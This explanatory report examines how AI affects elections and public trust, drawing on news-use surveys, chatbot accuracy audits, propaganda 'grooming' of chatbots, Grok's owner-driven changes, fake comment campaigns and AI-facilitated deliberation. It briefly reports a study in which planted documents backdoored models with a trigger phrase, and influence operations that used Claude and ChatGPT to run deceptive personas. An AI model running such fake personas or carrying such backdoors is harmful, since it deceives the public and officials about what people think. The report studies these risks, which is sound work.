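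*What We Now Know About AI and Elections* (Bode and Groome, 2026) describes surveys in which election officials said one of their main concerns was that AI-generated content would undermine public trust in elections. After a close vote, for example, a county may livestream its recount so that anyone can check that staff count every ballot properly. The stream can settle a dispute only if the losing side accepts that it is real.

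## Audits and surveys of the systems people use

In most of the experiments described so far, researchers chose which feed, chatbot or video to give people. Outside experiments, the possible harm depends on how many people use these systems for politics, how often the answers are wrong, and who can change them. Researchers estimate use with surveys and error with audits, in which they put a fixed set of questions to a system and check the answers.

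### How many people use feeds and chatbots for news

Reuters Institute's *Overview and key findings of the 2026 Digital News Report* (2026) surveyed about 97,500 people in 48 countries and territories. On average, more people got news from social media and video networks (54%) than from television (52%) or news organisations' own websites and apps (51%), for the first time. About 12% used only social media and video networks, twice the share in 2020. Weekly use of chatbots for news rose from 7% to 10% in a year, though not in the United States, Britain, France or Germany. Only 1% of people call AI their main source of news, according to Reuters Institute's *Emerging uses of AI chatbots for news* (2026), and use is highest among people who already follow the news closely.

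American surveys differ on how many people asked chatbots about the 2026 midterm elections. Three estimates appear in Pew Research Center's *Few Americans Say They Are Asking AI Chatbots for 2026 Election Information* (2026), AP-NORC's *State of the Facts 2026* (2026) and Caucus AI's *Who's Asking AI About the 2026 Election?* (2026). Javed's *Some young Michigan voters are turning to AI for political research* reports on a survey by the American Association of Political Consultants (AAPC) Foundation, and Lebanon24's *الذكاء الاصطناعي يدخل صناديق الاقتراع الأميركية* covers one by the National Conference on Citizenship with researchers from the Carter Center.

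| Survey | Result |
|---|---|
| Pew Research Center, October, 5,273 adults | 8% were using chatbots for information about the elections |
| AP-NORC, July and August, 1,036 adults | 11% got information about government from a chatbot at least once a day |
| Caucus AI, May, 1,892 people, weighted to match registered voters | 15% planned to seek political information from chatbots |
| AAPC Foundation | 20% of AI users had turned to it for political issues, elections or voting |
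| National Conference on Citizenship | 25% had used chatbots to learn about candidates for Congress or governor |

Much of the spread comes from the wording of the questions, since people who plan to use a chatbot may never do so. The AAPC Foundation's 20% also leaves out people who don't use AI. Mediafax's *Alegătorii din SUA apelează tot mai des la inteligența artificială* reports from the same survey that 61% of Americans use AI tools at least a few times a month. If the 20% refers to these users, it amounts to about 12% of all Americans. The National Conference's 25% was up from 14% two weeks earlier. Voters do look up candidates late, but such a fast rise may also reflect a difference in who answered. Pew's 8% is the best guide to deliberate use in mid-October because its sample is large and it recruits people at random instead of taking volunteers. Two in five of that 8%, or about 3%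 of adults, wanted suggestions on how to vote.

Many more people see AI answers without looking for them. States United's *AI and Elections* (2026), a report by an American election-protection group, cites a finding that 60% of adults read the AI summaries above their search results. The Standard reports that in the AAPC Foundation's survey, about 40% had received election details from such a summary. When people want to check a story about the midterms, 37% go first to an internet search and 4% to a chatbot, according to AP-NORC. An operator's influence depends greatly on reach, as the earlier referendum example showed, and by that measure search summaries matter more than chatbots.

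People use some of these sources more than they trust them. Across the 48 markets, 37% trust most news most of the time, but only 22% trust news on social media and 20% trust news from chatbots (Reuters Institute). In the United States, chatbots ranked last among 15 sources of information about government, with 7% trusting them a great deal or quite a bit. Mediafax reports that only 1% trust chatbots' political answers, but The Standard describes the same figure as the share who consider AI their *most* credible source of election information. The Standard's description is more plausible, and under it a person could trust chatbots fairly well and still name a newspaper as the most credible source.

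### How much of it a machine wrote

Estimates of how much online text is AI-generated range from under a tenth to three quarters because they count different things. Graphite, a search-marketing firm, ran a detector over 65,000 English-language articles in 2025 and classed about half of the newest ones as mostly AI-written. Ahrefs, another marketing firm, found some AI text on 74% of 900,000 new web pages, but only 2.5% of the pages were entirely AI-written. Jenna Russell and colleagues (2025) examined 186,000 articles from American newspapers and estimated that AI had written at least part of about 9% of them, usually without the newspaper disclosing it. These figures measure what is published rather than what people read. Graphite found that humans had written 86% of the articles that ranked in Google's results.

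Detection errors matter most when generated text is rare. Graphite's detector wrongly flagged 4.2% of articles from before ChatGPT existed. If half of all articles are AI-written, an error of that size barely changes the estimate, but if only 5% are, people wrote about 45% of the articles it flags. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), written with guidance from more than 100 experts, cites a study in which detectors for image and video deepfakes did about 50% worse on real-world fakes than on the standard test sets.

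Polls do not establish how much AI-generated content voters see, because they record only what voters believe they saw. Nearly 80% of registered voters in Scripps News' *40% of voters say they’ve been fooled by AI ads this campaign* (2026) said they saw content they believed was AI-generated at least once a day. In WSHU's *Poll finds voters concerned about AI-altered political content* (2026), more than half of voters in Connecticut, New York and New Jersey believed they had seen AI-made political content during the campaign. Such figures can include voters who mistook real videos for fakes, and they miss those who never discovered that a clip was fake. For the same reason, the 40% in the Scripps headline excludes people who were fooled by AI ads and never realized it.

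### Errors in answers about news and elections

The largest audit of news answers is *News Integrity in AI Assistants*, which the European Broadcasting Union and the BBC published in October 2025. Journalists from 22 public broadcasters in 18 countries put news questions in 14 languages to the free versions of ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity. They rated about 3,000 answers for accuracy, sourcing, context and the separation of fact from opinion. They found at least one significant problem in 45% of answers. Serious sourcing problems, such as links that did not support the claim, affected 31% of answers, and major accuracy problems affected 20%. Some assistants still named Francis as pope weeks after his death. Gemini had significant problems in 76% of its answers, mostly with sourcing.

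The figure for accuracy problems is less than half the 45%, which is often repeated as if it were the share of answers that were false. The journalists asked the assistants to use their own broadcaster's reporting where possible, which few ordinary users do. Broadcasters compete with AI companies for audiences. They also did not test human-written summaries the same way, so the audit can't show whether a hurried reader would have done better with a newspaper. The assistants do appear to be improving, since the share of answers with significant problems in the BBC's own tests fell from 51% in the first round, published in early 2025, to 37% in this one.

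Audits of AI answers to voting questions in 2026 produced results that look incompatible. States United tested ChatGPT and Google's AI search on registration, polling places, dates and candidates. In the autumn of 2025, 8.2% of ChatGPT's answers and 6.9% of Google's contained a factual error. The group found no factual errors in 402 answers collected the following January and February. The Brennan Center found at least one factual error in 32.5% of chatbot answers, according to MundoNow's *Voters Turn to AI Ahead of 2026 Elections* (2026).

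Part of the explanation is that the groups asked different questions. The Brennan Center pressed chatbots on election conspiracy theories and fabricated media, while States United asked routine questions that official websites answer. The States United figure is also less impressive than it looks. Its second round covered three states instead of six. Google also changed its format during the study and began to return bare lists of links, which make no statements that could be wrong. These lists accounted for all 79 answers in one of the three test conditions.

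Omissions were much more common than errors. ChatGPT left out declared candidates in 88.9% of its answers about who was running for governor. The problem was worst in Arizona, where at least nine people had declared and others could still join. ChatGPT mentioned the state's official election site in only 39.4% of its answers. An accurate but incomplete list may hurt a little-known candidate more than a wrong date would, because voters have no reason to look for a missing name.

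Model performance also varies by language. The Institute for Strategic Dialogue (ISD), a research group that studies extremism and disinformation, asked six models questions about ten states and collected 2,400 answers. MundoNow reports an average gap of 16% between performance in English and in Spanish on some general questions. A national error rate can therefore hide much worse performance for some voters.

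A linked source doesn't always support the AI answer that cites it. States United describes a test commissioned by The New York Times in which between 37% and 56% of Google's AI summaries, depending on the model, cited sources that did not support their claims. An unsupported answer may still be true, but readers can't confirm it by following the link. Across 27 markets, 42% of people who use chatbots for news say they always or often click through to the original story, close to the 44% for search engines. The share is 4% among all respondents, including those who never use chatbots for news.

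### Planted sources and missing ones

A chatbot that searches the web can repeat whatever it finds there, so propagandists have a reason to write for it. The Pravda network, a group of some 150 pro-Kremlin websites, published about 3.6 million articles in 2024, although few people visited them. In March 2025 NewsGuard, a company that rates news sites, tested ten chatbots on 15 false claims that the network had spread. The chatbots repeated the claims in about a third of their answers and rejected them in just under half. Schroeder, Cha and colleagues (2025), in *How malicious AI swarms can threaten democracy*, call the strategy of writing for chatbots "LLM grooming" and see the sites' poor design and duplicated articles as signs that the content is meant for machines. They expect false stories to enter the models themselves at the next round of training.

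Maxim Alyukov and colleagues reached a different conclusion in *LLMs grooming or data voids?* (2025). They asked four chatbots about false claims in Russian propaganda and found that 5% of answers repeated disinformation and 8% referred to Pravda sites. Those references appeared mainly in data voids, which are subjects that reliable outlets have covered so little that propaganda sites are among the only results. The chatbots may therefore have repeated propaganda because they found few credible sources, not because anyone had corrupted their training.

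The two audits used different questions. NewsGuard chose claims that the network was known to promote, and some of its prompts imitated a person trying to produce propaganda, which should push the rate up. ISD later put 300 questions about the war in Ukraine to four chatbots, and its results fit this explanation. Sources linked to the Russian state appeared in just over a tenth of answers to neutral questions but about a quarter of answers to malicious ones. A chatbot with a low average rate can still do badly on a new or obscure story, which is where a voter most needs help.

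For now, the data-void explanation fits the evidence better, but planting false content can still do harm. In February 2026 the BBC journalist Thomas Germain published an invented article on his own website that ranked him as a champion hot-dog eater among technology reporters. Within a day, ChatGPT and Google's AI were repeating the claim, which no other page on the subject existed to contradict. Poisoning the training data is also possible in principle. Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute showed in 2025 that 250 planted documents could make models of several sizes produce gibberish in response to a trigger phrase. Planting a political belief that thousands of accurate articles contradict is harder, and the study did not attempt it.

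Data voids may also be growing for reasons unrelated to Russia. The newsletter Anchor Change points out that several large news organisations now block AI companies from collecting their articles, which leaves models to draw on sources that don't. Local races already get little coverage. In NPR's *People are asking ChatGPT to help them decide how to vote* (2026), a West Virginian asks about immigration, and ChatGPT replies that one Senate candidate had published less detail on it than her opponent. Campaigns have noticed these gaps. The Standard describes a left-wing group that tracks what models write about candidates and recommends ways to change it, as well as right-wing research into the sources that models cite most.

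To distinguish between the two explanations, researchers could choose false claims that only propaganda sites had covered, publish accurate articles about a random half of them, and ask the chatbots again. If the false answers disappeared for that half, gaps in accurate coverage had caused them. If they persisted even with web search switched off, the claims had probably entered through training.

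### When owners change the answers

Outsiders can only try to influence a chatbot's sources, while its owner can rewrite its instructions. The fullest public record concerns Grok, the chatbot that Elon Musk's company xAI built into X. The table separates events that xAI acknowledged or anyone could observe from explanations that remain uncertain.

| When | On the record | Still inference |
|---|---|---|
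| February 2025 | Instructions told Grok to ignore sources saying that Musk or Donald Trump spread misinformation. xAI reversed this and blamed an employee | Whether anyone senior had wanted it |
| May 2025 | Grok brought up "white genocide" in South Africa in unrelated conversations. xAI blamed an unauthorised change to its instructions | Who made the change, and why |
| Early July 2025 | New instructions called media viewpoints biased and allowed "politically incorrect" claims if well supported. Grok then praised Hitler, and xAI apologised | Which part of the update caused it |
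| Mid-July 2025 | Grok 4 searched for Musk's own posts before answering some contested questions. xAI rewrote the instructions to stop this | Whether xAI had trained it to do so |
| November 2025 | Grok ranked Musk above leading athletes and thinkers. Musk blamed users' manipulative prompts | Whether training or instructions favoured him |

An exchange in July 2025 comes close to direct proof that Musk deliberately changed Grok's political answers. After Grok named misinformation as the biggest threat to Western civilisation, Musk publicly called the answer idiotic and promised to fix it. The next day, a new version named low birth rates instead. The New York Times' *How Elon Musk Is Remaking Grok in His Image* (2025) put 41 political questions to successive versions and found that by 11 July the answers had moved to the right on more than half of them and to the left on some others, mostly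 social issues. An owner can therefore change a chatbot's politics within a day, but not precisely. The clumsiest attempts drew attention because Grok's replies on X are public, and a slight lean in private conversations would be much harder to notice.

xAI is not the only company to steer a model. Google admitted in 2024 that it had tuned Gemini to show a diverse range of people and that the result was historically absurd images. Chinese rules require chatbots to uphold "core socialist values", and the Chinese model DeepSeek declines questions about the Tiananmen massacre. Some steering is also openly announced and plainly useful. Prem and Kshirsagar (2026), in *AI Election Policy*, list the companies' rules for the midterms, under which OpenAI shows vote counts from the Associated Press and Anthropic displays a banner that leads to a voter-information service. They did not test whether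 the products followed the rules. And as the psychologist Rafael Batista told NPR, the companies don't disclose how they train their commercial models or choose sources, so it's hard to know what biases shape the answers.

States United attributes Google's switch to bare links partly to commercial pressure because Google's AI, when asked, gave that as one of the reasons. The switch is well documented, but the AI's answer is not evidence of why it happened, because a language model composes a plausible explanation without access to Google's internal discussions.

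The record on X's feed is a similar mixture. In 2023 the newsletter Platformer reported, citing sources inside the company, that engineers had multiplied the reach of Musk's posts by a factor of 1,000 after a post by President Biden drew more views than his. Later that year journalists measured a delay of about five seconds on links from X to sites Musk had criticised, including The New York Times, which anyone could confirm by timing the links themselves.

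Studies of reach have to infer what the algorithm did. Timothy Graham and Mark Andrejevic (2024) found that views of Musk's posts rose by 138%, relative to their earlier level and to other prominent accounts, from about 13 July 2024, the day he endorsed Trump. They suspected a change to the algorithm. But a gunman had shot at Trump that same day, and a surge of interest in Musk's politics could have caused a similar rise. Jinyi Ye, Luca Luceri and Emilio Ferrara avoided this problem by controlling the behaviour of 120 automated accounts. New accounts with no political history received a feed that leaned right. Together with the field experiment on X's feed, this is good evidence that the algorithm delivered slanted content. It doesn't establish that anyone ordered the slant, since engagement-based ranking could also have produced it.

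### Who sees false content

Sceptics such as Budak and colleagues (2024) reply that exposure to false and inflammatory content is low on average and concentrated in a narrow fringe with strong motives to seek it out. Nir Grinberg and colleagues (2019) found that 1% of the American voters they tracked on Twitter accounted for 80% of exposures to fake news sites in 2016. In the same year, 1% of users saw 70% of the posts from Russia's Internet Research Agency, and researchers detected no effect on opinions or turnout, as Schroeder and colleagues acknowledge.

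Sharing was even more concentrated in 2020. Sahar Baribi-Bartov and colleagues (2024) followed 664,391 registered voters on Twitter and found that 0.3% of them shared 80% of the links to fake news sites. These people reached 5.2% of the registered voters on the platform.

Estimates of how much false content people see depend on what counts as false. All three findings concern known fake news sites or a single foreign operation. Jennifer Allen, Duncan Watts and David Rand (2024) found that posts flagged by fact-checkers made up 0.3% of views of vaccine content on Facebook in early 2021. A mainstream newspaper's accurate story about a doctor who died after his vaccination had more than six times as many views as all the flagged posts together. The researchers estimated that misleading but unflagged content did 46 times more than flagged posts to reduce people's willingness to be vaccinated.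 Science Feedback, a fact-checking group, sampled posts on contested subjects in four European countries in 2025 and judged about 20% of those on TikTok misleading, compared with 2% on LinkedIn. Its rates are high partly because it searched for subjects that attract falsehoods.

The concentration finding is strong for fake news sites, but it doesn't apply to AI summaries or popular chatbots. People have to follow or seek out a fringe site, whereas a search summary appears above the results for everyone who types a similar question. An error in that summary would reach the moderate and uninterested voters who, according to the sceptics' data, are largely safe from fake news.

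### Trust before and after chatbots

Sceptics also argue that trust was falling before these systems mattered. The Reuters Institute cites research on a long decline in trust in governments and parties, with a marked drop for parliaments after the 2008 financial crisis, and notes that politicians' attacks on journalists have also done damage. In the United States, trust in information from federal agencies depends heavily on who is president. Between 2024 and 2026, the share with at least a moderate amount of trust rose from 26% to 49% among Republicans and fell from 72% to 41% among Democrats (AP-NORC), opposite shifts that a change in the feeds could not easily explain.

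Americans report less difficulty telling what is true than they did in 2019. That year, 31% said it was easy to know whether information was true and 47% found it difficult. By 2026, after almost four years of ChatGPT, 37% found it easy and 28% difficult. But the share who found it easy to know whether election candidates were telling the truth fell from 36% in 2024 to 25% in 2026, and the other five measures of election information also worsened. Midterms have more candidates and less coverage than presidential races, which may account for some of the decline.

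Feeds may still have added to an older decline. Trust in news stayed at 40% for three years before falling to 37%, and the Reuters Institute attributes part of the fall to people moving from newspapers and broadcasters to platforms they trust less. If people trust half of what they read in newspapers and 22% of what they see on social media, moving a tenth of their reading from newspapers to social media lowers their average trust by 2.8 points, even though their opinion of each source is unchanged. This is less serious than a general loss of belief in news, and it is consistent with the finding that trust in the most widely used news brands has held up better than trust in news overall.

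The figures most relevant to epistemic collapse measure trust in election certification. In a survey before the midterms, 32% of Americans had little or no trust in government certifications of the result, while 34% trusted them a great deal or quite a bit. Certification is one of the main ways a country settles who won, so this distrust is a serious weakness whatever caused it.

### Manipulation outside the laboratory

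Bengio and colleagues conclude that people have used AI to influence others in the real world but that the practice is "not yet widespread". They found limited systematic evidence that using AI this way works better than using content written by people. AI companies that investigated influence operations using their own models found little sign that people had shared the output widely. According to the report, AI accounts for about 1% of the content flagged as misleading on social media, close to Meta's figure for 2024.

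The report gives several reasons why effects measured in the laboratory may be smaller outside it. Getting a message in front of people often costs more than writing it. Changing one's mind has consequences in real life that it doesn't have in a survey, and rival messages compete for attention. The cost of reaching people is less of an obstacle for the owner of a popular assistant or feed.

This assessment appeared in February 2026, before the midterm campaign. It also relies on the companies' own investigations, which can cover only their own services and would miss a group running a freely available model on its own computers. Bengio and colleagues call for more research under realistic conditions and for studies of the systems that distribute content.

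### Linking use to effects

An audit records how a system answers a researcher's question. Estimating the effect on an election also requires knowing how many voters asked something similar, whether they believed the answer, and whether it changed their vote. If 8% of adults use chatbots for election information and a third of the answers contain an error, the share of adults misled could be higher or lower than 2.7%, because some errors will be trivial, some users will check the answers, and others will ask several questions and see more than one mistake.

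Surveys don't show which factor causes the other, as was also true for heavy AI use and critical thinking. 44% of people who use chatbots for news trust the news they get there, compared with 17% of everyone else (Reuters Institute). Chatbot use for news is also highest at the two political extremes, but one explanation in the same survey is that people with strong views tend to be more interested in news.

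Trends can at least rule out some explanations. In the United States, trust in news fell by five points in a year when the use of chatbots for news did not grow, so growing use cannot have caused that fall. AI summaries and generated content in feeds remain possible causes because the survey's chatbot question does not cover them.

The uneven release of products may offer researchers a better opportunity. As of March 2026, Google had introduced its AI summaries in every market that the Reuters Institute surveys except France. If the summaries arrive there, researchers could question French voters about current affairs before and after the launch, and do the same in neighbouring countries where access to the summaries had not changed. They could see whether French voters became better or worse informed, and whether more of them made the same mistakes.

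## Fake public support and AI-assisted consultation

Elections are too infrequent to show officials what the public thinks of a particular rule, so governments also read letters, petitions and responses to consultations. Anyone who wants a rule passed or dropped can fake these to mislead officials about what voters think, without changing any voter's mind. Language models make the fakes cheaper to produce, but they also let officials take in more opinions than any staff could read.

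### The net neutrality comments

In 2017 the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) proposed to repeal America's net neutrality rules, which stopped internet providers from blocking or slowing websites or charging companies more for faster delivery. American agencies usually have to publish a proposed rule and consider public comments before finalizing it, a procedure called notice and comment. The FCC received more than 22 million comments. New York's Attorney General, Letitia James, concluded in 2021 that nearly 18 million were fake (Arbel, 2021, *New York Attorney General*).

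| Source of the fakes | Comments | Position |
|---|---|---|
| Campaign funded by Broadband for America, an industry group | More than 8.5 million | For repeal |
| A 19-year-old in California | More than 7.7 million | Against repeal |
| A group that investigators could not identify | More than 1.6 million | Against repeal |

Broadband for America, whose members include AT&T and Comcast, spent $4.2 million on its campaign. According to internal documents, it aimed to give the FCC's chairman "volume and intellectual cover" for the repeal. The campaign hired lead generators, firms that collect people's contact details for marketers, to sign up supporters, but these firms copied names and addresses they already held and claimed that the people had agreed. One used details stolen in a data breach. The campaign also sent half a million fake letters to Congress. The Californian used a script to submit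 his comments automatically, so he didn't need a similar budget.

James found no evidence that the broadband companies had direct knowledge of the fraud, so she concluded that they had not broken New York law. She did find that the organisers had ignored warning signs and hidden the industry's role. Three lead generators agreed to pay $4.4 million and change their practices, and three more settled for $615,000 in 2023. The FCC had already voted to repeal the rules in December 2017.

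The two sides had similar numbers of fake comments, about 8.5 million and 9.3 million. The fakes also hid how one-sided the unique comments were. Ryan Singel of Stanford set aside the duplicated texts in 2018 and found that 99.7% of the roughly 800,000 unique comments opposed the repeal.

Duplication also made the fraud easy to spot. Brookings' *How generative AI impacts democratic engagement*, by the political scientists Sarah Kreps and Douglas Kriner, reports that 6% of the comments were unique and that seven texts made up 38% of the total. Blackwood's *Lawmakers struggle to differentiate AI and human emails* (2023) attributes the comments to language models, but the investigation found copied names and simple automation. Farrell and Schneier's *Grassroots’ Bot Campaigns are Coming* warns that AI removes the crudeness that exposed the scheme.

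*Fraudulent Malattributed Comments in Agency Rulemaking*, a law review article, calls the alarm over fake comments overwrought and attributes it to a misunderstanding of notice and comment, which is not a vote. Marcum and Paine (2026), in *How Many Comments is a Lot?*, point out that the law does not require agencies to consider how many comments they receive, only what the comments argue. A false name therefore does not make a good argument weaker. This reply works best for a federal agency whose lawyers must answer each point in writing, and less well for politicians and reporters, who do pay attention to the number of comments.

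### Comment campaigns in 2025 and 2026

The South Coast Air Quality Management District regulates air pollution in much of Southern California. In June 2025 its board considered rules imposing fees on new gas furnaces and water heaters. The district expected the rules to prevent nearly 2,500 premature deaths. The board usually receives a handful of comments on an agenda item, but it received more than 20,000 emails opposing these rules, and it rejected them 7 to 5.

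The emails came through CiviClick, which advertises itself as an AI-powered advocacy platform, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Southern California air board rejected pollution rules after AI-generated flood of comments* (2026). Matt Klink, a public affairs consultant, ran the campaign and did not answer questions about who paid for it. The district's staff contacted a small sample of the senders, and five replied. Two confirmed their messages and three knew nothing about them.

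Three denials out of five don't establish mass fakery, because even if the five were a random sample, the true share of false messages could be anywhere from about 15% to 95%. CiviClick's chief executive suggested that people had forgotten. After the article appeared, he also said that AI had not written the letters in this campaign, although other clients were using the tool to write theirs. The number of messages alone doesn't prove fraud either. The company claimed to have contacted more than half a million people, so 20,000 messages would be a response rate of about 4%.

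Insiders told the newspaper that the emails almost certainly influenced the board. The board also faced other pressure in the same direction. Government Technology's *AI-Generated Comments Swayed California Air Decision* reports that a federal prosecutor threatened to sue over any penalty on gas appliances and that residents at the meeting were worried about the cost.

The Los Angeles Times opinion piece *Investigate the AI campaigns flooding public agencies with fake comments* (2026) describes two similar cases. Ten people in the San Francisco Bay Area said someone had forged emails in their names about clean air rules, through another platform that advertises its use of AI. Some North Carolina residents said they knew nothing about CiviClick messages sent in their names to support a gas pipeline. CleanTechnica's *California Lawmakers Urge Attorney General to Investigate AI Astroturf Campaign*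 (2026) reports that California lawmakers asked the state's attorney general to investigate the South Coast campaign. As in 2017, the common complaint in these cases is that real people's names were used without their knowledge. It is still unclear how much of the text an AI model wrote.

Faking a large response did not require fake comments. Until September 2026, the federal site regulations.gov asked anyone who attached a file how many people it represented, and added the answer to the public total. In *GSA Closed the Comment Count Loophole on Regulations.gov*, Marcum and Haddad (2026) describe a test in which they raised one total from 310 to over a million in a day. Reporters had cited 500,000 comments on a proposed rule about federal grants, when the true number was just over 164,000.

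The number of public comments on federal rules was rising well before chatbots. Marcum and Paine count about 46,000 published comments a year from 2000 to 2007, 279,000 a year from 2008 to 2015, and 1.52 million a year over the next decade. A few proposals that attract organised campaigns account for much of the total.

Agencies use software to group near-identical comments, so that 20,000 copies of a form letter count as one argument with 20,000 signatures. *DOCKET* (2026), a collection of federal comments for testing AI tools, warns that campaigns increasingly defeat this software by shuffling sentences or having a model rewrite each letter. Detecting such rewrites reliably remains an unsolved problem, so an agency could mistake one organiser's argument for thousands of independent ones. ACUS (2024), a federal body that advises agencies on procedure, pointed officials to its 2021 recommendations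 on mass, computer-generated and falsely attributed comments. In October 2026 it asked the public how agencies should now process comments.

### Machine-written letters to state legislators

In 2020, Kreps and Kriner tested whether state legislators treat machine-written letters differently from human-written ones. Students wrote left-wing and right-wing letters on gun control, reproductive rights, policing, taxes, health and education. Kreps and Kriner gave 12 of these as examples to GPT-3, a forerunner of the models behind ChatGPT, which produced 100 new letters for each position on each issue. A program then sent 32,398 emails to about 7,200 legislators, alternating between human and machine letters.

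Legislators replied to 17.3% of the human-written letters and 15.4% of the machine-written ones, a small but statistically significant difference. The reply rates were almost identical on gun control and health. On education, the machine-written letters got slightly more replies, though the difference was not significant. They got fewer on policing, reproductive rights and taxes, by no more than about four percentage points.

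Replies measure belief only indirectly, since an office may answer a letter it doubts. The experiment also did not test whether any letter changed a legislator's vote. Some recipients noticed oddities, such as a "Rebecca Johnson" who introduced herself as a single father. Others noticed that the letters lacked the local detail they expected, or represented districts small enough that they could recognise a false name. Members of Congress have far too many constituents to rely on recognising names. Newer models also make fewer such mistakes, so a repeat of the experiment today would probably find a smaller gap in reply rates.

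Kreps and Kriner advise legislators to give less weight to the volume of mail and more to district polls and town meetings. They also mention software that identifies machine-written text with close to 90% accuracy. However, such software cannot distinguish an invented constituent from a real one who asked a chatbot for help.

### When real letters stop showing effort

Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues pointed out that once most people draft their letters with AI, a fluent letter no longer shows that its writer cares. The number of letters also becomes harder to interpret. *Blissful (A)Ignorance* (2025) applies signalling theory, from economics, to written messages. A signal is credible when it is hard to send, for example because it is difficult to fake or requires a sacrifice. A letter to a minister used to take an evening to write, and generated text removes that effort.

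Suppose the identity card would seriously affect 5,000 people, while a new parking charge mildly annoys 50,000. The response rates below are invented.

| | Letters about the card | Letters about parking |
|---|---|---|
| A letter takes an evening | 2,000 (40% write) | 500 (1% write) |
| A letter takes a minute | 4,000 (80% write) | 15,000 (30% write) |

When letters take a lot of effort to write, the minister hears mostly about the card. When they take little effort, letters about parking outnumber those about the card by almost four to one, although nobody has lied or changed their opinion. The second count is a better guide to how many people object, and the first to how strongly they object. An official who reads the new mail as if letters still took a lot of effort will misjudge both.

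*Introducing AI to an Online Petition Platform Changed Outputs but not Outcomes* (2025) compared petitions from before and after a site offered its users an AI writing tool. A detector classed 9.4% of the earlier sample as AI-written and 53.3% of the later one. Raters scored the later petitions higher for writing quality (3.43 vs. 2.73) and persuasiveness (3.12 vs. 2.46), but those petitions did not achieve better outcomes.

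Readers may be slow to adjust to AI-written messages. *Blissful (A)Ignorance* reports that people still form overly positive impressions of those who send them well-written messages, despite the wide use of AI. McCabe, an elected representative, writes in *Arguing with the Machine* that conscientious legislators are the most exposed because they feel obliged to answer serious-looking arguments point by point. Few offices have enough staff to do this. Noveck (2025) told Congress that it receives more than 81 million communications a year and that its committees have about 40% fewer staff than in 1980.

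Discounting all mail instead would harm the people who write genuine letters. In testimony summarised by Ohio State University, the political scientist Michael Neblo said that 40% of citizens already believe their members of Congress don't care about their concerns. The liar's dividend also applies to public opinion, since a minister who receives 20,000 genuine letters can dismiss them as the work of bots.

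Letters that took time and skill to write were never a fair sample either. They favoured people with free evenings and a good education. AI tools can help people the old system missed, such as night-shift workers and recent immigrants, write to the minister. Checking that each sender exists would stop invented constituents without shutting these people out. To learn how strongly people feel, the ministry could ask for details a model can't supply, such as what happened when the writer's own card failed at a pharmacy.

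### AI swarms and the appearance of agreement

Fake support can also mislead fellow citizens, who take cues from what others seem to think. Suppose a reader considers a claim as likely to be true as false, and each commenter on it is right 60% of the time. If ten independent commenters all call it true, her odds should rise to about 58 to 1 (1.5 multiplied by itself ten times). If one person runs all ten accounts, they provide only as much evidence as one commenter, and her odds should be 1.5 to 1. Whoever fakes a consensus benefits when readers mistake the second case for the first.

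Schroeder and colleagues warn that "malicious AI swarms" could fake a public consensus far more convincingly than older bots. They define a swarm as a set of AI-controlled agents that keep persistent identities and memories, and pursue shared goals in varied words. By their definition, the agents also adapt to people's reactions, need little human supervision and can work across several platforms. Older networks mostly repeated the same text on a schedule, and platforms caught them because the accounts behaved too much alike. Agents that write differently and post at different hours would be harder to catch this way.

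Parts of this already exist, but the evidence gets thinner as the claims get larger.

| Claim | Evidence |
|---|---|
| AI personas can pass as people in a live forum | Demonstrated on Reddit |
| One model can direct many accounts | Documented in a commercial operation in 2025 |
| Groups of agents develop shared norms | Laboratory experiments with AI agents |
| Swarms run millions of small tests and improve themselves | Projected |
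| Swarms shift elections or destroy trust in courts | Projected, and conditional on how platforms and institutions respond |

The Reddit case was an academic experiment that nobody in the forum had agreed to. Between November 2024 and March 2025, researchers from the University of Zurich posted more than 1,700 AI-written comments in r/changemyview, where people state an opinion and reward anyone who changes it. The accounts posed as a rape survivor, a trauma counsellor and a Black man who opposed Black Lives Matter, among others. For some replies, another model first inferred the recipient's age, sex, ethnicity, location and politics from their past posts. In a draft paper, the team reported that the AI comments changed people's minds three to six times as often as human comments.

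The forum's rules banned undisclosed AI. The moderators learned of the study only after it ended, and they complained publicly in April 2025. Reddit's chief lawyer called the experiment morally and legally wrong. The university gave the lead researcher a formal warning and promised stricter review, and the team decided not to publish. The researchers had argued that telling users would have made a realistic test impossible. Kreps and Kriner also deceived their subjects, but they sent letters about public business to public officials, whereas the Reddit experiment deceived people who were confiding in a supposed fellow rape victim.

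The draft's persuasion figures deserve little weight because no journal reviewed it and the human comparison was not randomised. It offers better evidence that AI personas could take part in a busy forum for months without its members raising the alarm. Unlike a swarm, the accounts did not pretend to agree with one another, and the researchers checked each comment before posting it.

Covert operators have run more coordinated campaigns. In April 2025 Anthropic reported that a commercial influence service had used its model Claude to run more than 100 personas on X and Facebook for several clients. The service used Claude to write comments and to decide when each persona should like, share or reply to a post. The personas interacted with tens of thousands of real accounts, but none of their content went viral. In June 2025 OpenAI described a marketing firm in the Philippines that had used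 ChatGPT to write large numbers of short comments supporting President Ferdinand Marcos Jr. Both cases show attempts to fake public consensus, but they do not establish that the public was deceived.

*Don't Panic Yet*, a sceptical review of AI in elections, also stresses how hard it is to reach and persuade people. This is a good reason to doubt that a swarm could swing a national vote. The argument applies less to a town's discussion group or a small consultation, where the audience has already gathered and thirty invented neighbours could outnumber the real ones.

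Schroeder and colleagues want platforms to look for suspicious coordination rather than judge whether each post is true. But real protest movements also produce sudden bursts of similar messages, and swarm operators will learn to imitate those movements. Requiring proof that each account belongs to a human would make swarms more expensive to run. It would also shut out people without identity documents, and it would endanger dissidents who rely on anonymity unless platforms let verified users post without revealing their names.

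### Using AI to find common ground

Traditional deliberation avoids fake participants by selecting real people and having them meet in person. This is expensive, and citizens' assemblies typically have only 50 to 200 members. Enríquez, Pei and Pentland (2026) argue in *AI Should Facilitate Democratic Deliberation at Scale* that language models could lower the cost by prompting people to reflect, summarising thousands of contributions and keeping discussion civil.

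The best-known test is the "Habermas Machine", which Michael Henry Tessler and colleagues at Google DeepMind described in *Science* in 2024 and named after the philosopher. It works in small groups of about five people:

1. Each member writes an opinion on a question, such as whether to lower the voting age to 16.
2. A language model drafts many possible group statements from these opinions.
3. A second model predicts how each member would rank the drafts. Software combines the predicted rankings, as in an election, and shows the group the winner.
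4. Members criticise the statement in writing, the system revises it, and they judge the new version.

The experiments involved 5,734 people in Britain. Participants preferred the machine's statement to one by a human mediator 56% of the time. The mediators were ordinary participants chosen at random, so the result does not show that the system would beat a professional. Agreement among group members also rose by about eight percentage points. The revised statements kept to the majority's position but incorporated the minority's criticisms. A virtual citizens' assembly of 200 people, selected to resemble the British population, produced similar results.

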